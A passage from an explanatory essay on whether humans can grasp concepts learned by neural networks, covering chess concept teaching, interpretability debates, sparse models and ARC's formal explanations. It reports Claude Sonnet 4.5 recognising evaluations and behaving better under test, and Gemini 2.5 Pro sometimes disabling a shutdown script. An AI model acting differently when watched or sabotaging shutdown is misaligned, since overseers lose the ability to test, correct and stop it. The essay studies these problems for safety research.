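|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of 0.12. But whole-puzzle gains distributed this way would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably not just luck, but its size is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

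All four players had the same kind of lesson, so there was no comparison group. They may have improved partly because the lesson taught them to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with champions, who already look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept. A second group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, as some of the networks did, could have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

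### Finding the move and explaining the concept

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring the piece into play. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into weakening the king's protection by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a bishop and a knight worth 6 points together. White is better after this exchange if the pawn is on h6, but would be losing if it were still on h7.

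In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's king. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster clearly explained the purpose of the queen move but called the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

So people can follow each of these plans, but nobody has clearly said what makes them examples of one concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve the positions of White's pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also graphed its links to concepts that people already have, such as control of space. These links give a rough idea of what the concept is, but not of when a player should use it.

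A puzzle counted as solved when the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution. Schut and colleagues also asked the players to summarise their thinking, but giving a good reason for one move is easier than stating a concept that covers many positions. The grandmasters may have learned the concept the way native speakers learn grammar, recognising new cases without being able to state the rule. If so, they could predict some of AlphaZero's moves but couldn't write an explanation for someone who hadn't seen the examples.

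If the gains came from the concepts, people can learn at least some of what is missing from human games. This is evidence against the idea that people can't understand any of the concepts that only machines use. It gives little support to the strong principle, which covers every important concept, including those the researchers filtered out.

### Giving machine concepts names

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts. They argue that a familiar label makes it easy for researchers to assume the machine's concept matches their own. For instance, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. People can also combine new words with old ones, as they combine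 "house" and "boat" in "houseboat", instead of repeating a long description.

To make a new word, the researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example contains a request that uses the word, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts the numbers until the word makes the preferred answers more likely. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

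Researchers tested a new word for diversity on Gemma, a language model from Google. Without the word, Gemma's guesses at a number from 1 to 9 were nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. Ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

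This word taught the model a human concept, but another was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a word to stand for what the high-scoring answers had and the low-scoring ones lacked. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe and wanted the answer to be "extremely" the new word, Gemma gave an enthusiastic recipe. When they wanted it to be "extremely not" the word, Gemma refused, as though the recipe were dangerous. Over 50 answers of each kind, Gemma's average score was 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind and 3.2 for the second.

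The new word helped the researchers see that Gemma tends to score refusals low, but they understood this by describing the answers in ordinary English. Hewitt and colleagues agree that referring to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. They also concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. If people could always follow such a description, no concept would be alien, so the researchers' case for new words is mostly about convenience.

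They are less optimistic about people understanding some behaviour. A meaningless change to one word of a request can drastically change a model's answer, and they expect that people will never be able to reason about all such cases. They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people. Neither prediction is based on an experiment in which people tried and failed to learn a concept.

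### Concepts with too many interacting parts

Naming a concept may not help if it has more interacting parts than a person can hold in mind. People do no better than chance at interpreting five interacting variables at once. If ten features of a position, each present or absent, determine whether a chess move is right, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.

If a move is right whenever an odd number of features are present, a player can count them and quickly learn the rule. If the right combinations follow no pattern, a word for them would only name a long list. A player could look up each case but would never develop an intuition for the concept. The list would still contain everything the program encodes about these combinations, so the concept would not be alien, even though no one could grasp it unaided.

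A concept between these extremes would be a better candidate. A network could learn its pattern from examples, but the pattern would not break down into pieces that people could understand. The AlphaZero study can't rule out such concepts because its method favours directions that involve few units and, as Schut and colleagues accept, may miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

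The number of parts a person can handle also depends on training. An experienced player sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as one chunk, while a beginner sees each piece separately. Schut and colleagues chose champions because AlphaZero's concepts might be just beyond what such players already knew. Had beginners failed the same test, it would have shown very little about the limits of human understanding.

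### Evidence for an alien concept

Failing to find human concepts in a network doesn't show that it uses alien ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". But those layers may have dropped information the network no longer needed to choose a move, or they may use new concepts that people could learn.

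The grandmasters' lack of improvement on five of the concepts is also weak evidence that they failed to learn them. Suppose a lesson raises a player's chance of solving each puzzle from 25 to 50 per cent. With only four puzzles before and four after, the player would still show no improvement about a third of the time. Among 13 concepts, we would expect no improvement on four or five even if the players had learned something about every one.

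A convincing experiment would look for concepts that networks learn easily and people don't. Researchers would first change a concept's direction in the program's activations and check that the program's moves changed in the relevant positions. Many strong players would then study the concept through examples and explanations, with notes, computers and as much time as they wanted. The concept would begin to look alien if these players did no better on new positions than players who had studied unrelated positions. The same players would also have to learn other concepts that were just as hard for the networks, since otherwise the teaching might be at fault. Attempts to break the concept into simpler parts would also have to fail.

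Even then, someone might find a better way to teach the concept. To rule that out, researchers would have to explain why no human could learn it. People can explain why a rat fails in a prime-number maze because they understand prime numbers. If no human understood the concept, researchers would have to work out what human minds lacked without understanding the concept themselves.

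## What researchers do when a full explanation is out of reach

Researchers have not fully explained any large language model, though they also have not shown that any network depends on a concept people can't learn. For now, anyone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving people, or why it made a mistake, has to work without a full explanation. Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for one.

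### A dispute about aims

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. His strongest reason is that a model that had learned to deceive people might behave perfectly whenever they tested it. He compares relying on its behaviour to trying to identify terrorists by asking people if they are terrorists.

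Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027. It had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

Finding problems with a scan is a more modest goal than explaining everything. An MRI shows where blood flows in a patient's brain, but nobody can tell from it how the patient adds 7 and 5. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar point in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think researchers should plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability won't work.

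Their main argument is that a leading model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a person's short-term memory can hold only about a paragraph, or a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If such a short text captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

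This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever hold a whole language model in mind, but it doesn't rule out a long explanation that people read a piece at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a stronger argument about rare cases. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, and systems often do harm in exceptional cases. They also list methods that gave disappointing results. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one ability of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many units, much as meteorologists study the weather without following each molecule of air.

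Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete explanations. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by trying them on practical tasks. Nanda (2025) reported in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting ideas when researchers didn't know what a model was doing. If researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, much simpler methods worked better.

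The team's best argument is that all of its field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. It says full explanations still seem far off, but doesn't claim they are impossible. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts make up for it, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the disabled part was doing. In mid-2026, Neel Nanda's profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, still described him as having grown more pessimistic about full explanations since mid-2024.

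Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He argued that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future models will probably be very different from today's. He conceded that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can think of for an explanation.

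A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model. Answering even a single question with certainty would require all of it, because someone who looked up only the relevant parts couldn't rule out that something elsewhere in the model would overturn the answer. The commenter was thinking of one person who doesn't hand the work to another system. A team with computers could divide up the checking, although known hardness results suggest that some of it could take impossibly long.

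The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The DeepMind team calls full explanation "one bet among several" and thinks some researchers should continue with it. The camps disagree mainly about how to spend the next few years, not about what human minds can grasp.

### Explaining one behaviour

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

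Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. They recorded the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and subtracted those for one like "you are talking to a real user". If three units had activations of 5, 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 1, 2 and 0 for the second, the direction would be 4, 0 and 1. When the team subtracted the direction they had found from the model's activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

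The team found the direction using only a pair of prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything they got from sparse autoencoders. But altering a model's activations can have side effects, so the change might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes ruling this out as a core difficulty of such work. One check is to subtract an unrelated direction of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.

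An explanation like this is easy to follow, and it passes the test of intervention for one behaviour. It predicts that misbehaviour should become more common, but not by how much or in which cases. It can't be used for rebuilding, because nobody could write even a small part of Sonnet from it.

For some purposes, researchers don't need to look at activations. In another of the DeepMind team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59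 shows that a model's description of its own method can be wrong, so the effect of the new instruction is better evidence than the written reasoning.

### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also train a network to have far fewer connections, which leaves them less to trace when they want to know what a unit does. In an ordinary network, each unit in one layer typically affects every unit in the next, so two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them. If training forces all but one in a thousand of these weights to be zero, only 1,000 connections are left, and each unit in the second layer has one input on average.

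In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models this way. For each of several simple tasks, they removed parts of a model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse models' circuits were on average roughly 16 times smaller than those found the same way in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the few units in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

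Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one found in an ordinary language model in 2022. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. A sparse model can do something similarly complex with about six channels and units, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. He admits that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the earlier researchers had to explain a model that already existed.

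Later work has examined single connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This isn't true of ordinary models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Forcing most of a model's weights to zero makes it worse at predicting text. Gao accepts that the approach can't itself scale up to the most capable models, and the DeepMind team sees no sign that networks designed to be readable will become efficient enough to reach that scale. Even in a sparse model, units chosen at random are much harder to understand than those in the circuits the researchers picked out.

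An explanation of one of these small circuits can meet all four tests. People can follow it, predict what the circuit will do, say what will happen if they cut a connection, and probably write a similar circuit by hand. But the circuit comes from a weaker model that researchers trained for the purpose, and the models people use may do the same task differently. To narrow this gap, Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. Gao thinks bridges might one day help people understand a small slice of an ordinary model.

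### Explaining the training instead of the weights

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording suggested a different approach. If a short program can train a network with millions of weights, people may do better to explain the program than the finished network. They would describe the examples the network learned from, the errors that training was meant to reduce and the rule that changed the weights. Amodei quotes Chris Olah's version of the underlying idea, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Describing how a network was trained may explain a good deal about it without accounting for every weight.

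The account of grokking as a competition between memorised answers and a general method is a good result of this kind. It led to the new and correct prediction that networks could also lose the general method.

Knowing how a network was trained can help researchers predict which algorithm it learned, since how much freedom the attention step had largely determined whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. But researchers knew about these two algorithms only because they had taken such networks apart. They also can't work out from the training recipe which frequencies to remove to break a particular network, because those depend on its random starting point.

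Explaining how a network was trained gives people a short account they can follow and some predictions about the network's general behaviour, but few predictions about what changing particular parts would do. It only weakly meets the test of rebuilding, because people can train another network but still can't write one directly.

Lillicrap and Kording conjectured that the rules by which a brain grows and learns might also be far simpler than the resulting brain. They wanted neuroscientists to study development and learning more closely. This research might explain why ants have a circuit for finding their way home and how that circuit forms, but Gallistel would still want to know how the finished circuit adds each step to the running total.

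### Descriptions written by machines

The remaining response is to automate the explanations. Nobody could describe 30 million features by hand, so Anthropic has used a language model to label them. Researchers commonly show a model pieces of text that strongly activate a unit or feature and ask it to describe what they have in common. They then give only the description to another copy of the model and ask it to predict the activations on other text. If the description is "words about music", the copy should predict a high activation for "violin" and a low one for "spanner".

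Most such descriptions have been poor. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well it predicted the unit's activations, with 1 for a perfect match. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8. Some of the low scores may be due to the units themselves, which often respond to several unrelated things. Features are usually easier to describe.

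Even a good score can mislead. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a unit seemed to respond to one clear type of sentence, but to a different type when the researchers used another collection of text. Gao describes a more demanding test, in which researchers replace a model's real activations with those predicted from the descriptions and check whether the model still works.

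People can read a machine-written label, and it can help them predict when a unit will be active. But it doesn't show what the unit contributes to the answer, so on its own it fails the tests of intervention and rebuilding.

### Explanations that no person is meant to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, doesn't require explanations to be understandable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) treats an explanation as a text in a formal language, which might be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program would read the text and calculate something people want to know, such as how often a model will do something catastrophic.

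ARC gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it just by running the model and watching would take about 10¹⁸ runs. If researchers knew how the conditions combined, they could estimate the chance of each one separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

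ARC measures an explanation against random sampling. If researchers run a network on N random inputs and average the results, the typical error is

√(variance / N)

where the variance measures how much the result differs from one input to the next. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so 100 runs give an accuracy that is typically off by about 2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, from which a program could do at least as well in the same time. The program would have to work from the network's structure and not by generalising from examples. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It is not yet a fully formal claim, since ARC has no exact definition of reasoning from structure.

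ARC has tested itself on some extremely small networks. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) fall into four families, each with its own simple task. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a sequence of numbers and must give the position of the second largest. The table shows the three networks from this family that ARC describes in detail, along with the accuracy of a network that researchers wrote by hand for the same task.

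| Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Trained network's accuracy | Handwritten network's accuracy | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The handwritten network for this case has two units, and all its weights are 1 or −1. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, its units have activations of 3 and 0 after the first number and 2 and 0 after the second. The final activations give the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so the network correctly picks the 3. The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly mismatched weights. The researchers calculated from the mismatch that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the error rate they measured.

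In the largest of the three networks, they worked out what 5 of the 16 units do. Some of these keep track of the largest number so far while leaving one number out. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the number left out is the largest. For 4, 9 and 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, but leaving out the 4 or the 7 still gives 9. The researchers used this idea to write their own network with 22 units. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to theirs, so they had found a good way to do the task but not a faithful explanation of how the trained network does it.

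ARC couldn't fully explain a network with 432 weights, although Nanda and colleagues had explained one with about 227,000. ARC has a stricter standard, because it wants to calculate a network's accuracy from the explanation and leave nothing important out. The network Nanda and colleagues studied also used a single neat method for modular addition, while most of the unexplained units in ARC's network have many connections. ARC's result shows how far anyone is from fully understanding a language model by that standard, but it doesn't show that the small network is beyond human understanding.

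Searching a finished network for its circuits can take impossibly long, so ARC hopes to build the explanation while the network trains. It also conjectures that this might take no more computing time than the training itself, which would at most double the total computing time. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet".

If ARC's method succeeded, it would do well on prediction and probably on intervention too, since ARC proposes to check its estimates by randomly altering a network's weights and seeing whether the estimates still match. No one would need to be able to follow the explanation or rebuild the network from it. ARC accepts that its work may therefore not be "interpretability".

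Mathematicians now face a similar choice with proofs. Both they and language models can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

If Lean accepts a proof, people can be very confident that the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, even if none of them has read the proof. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. They also may not know why the theorem is true or which idea in the proof would help with another problem. If a language model wrote the proof, the model's computation remains as obscure as before, because the proof doesn't show how the model found it.

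Running a small network on every possible sum gives a proof of the same kind, since nobody learns from it how the network adds. The proof predicts the network's answers perfectly, and each line is trivial to check, but it otherwise meets none of the remaining three tests.

People can trust Lean partly because a fairly small program, whose rules they understand, makes the final check. By contrast, when one language model grades another's description of a unit, nobody has fully explained how the grader works. People can also keep studying a proof after Lean has checked it, and someone may later find a simple idea in it that can be explained in a sentence, like the one behind the old method of multiplying by halving and doubling.
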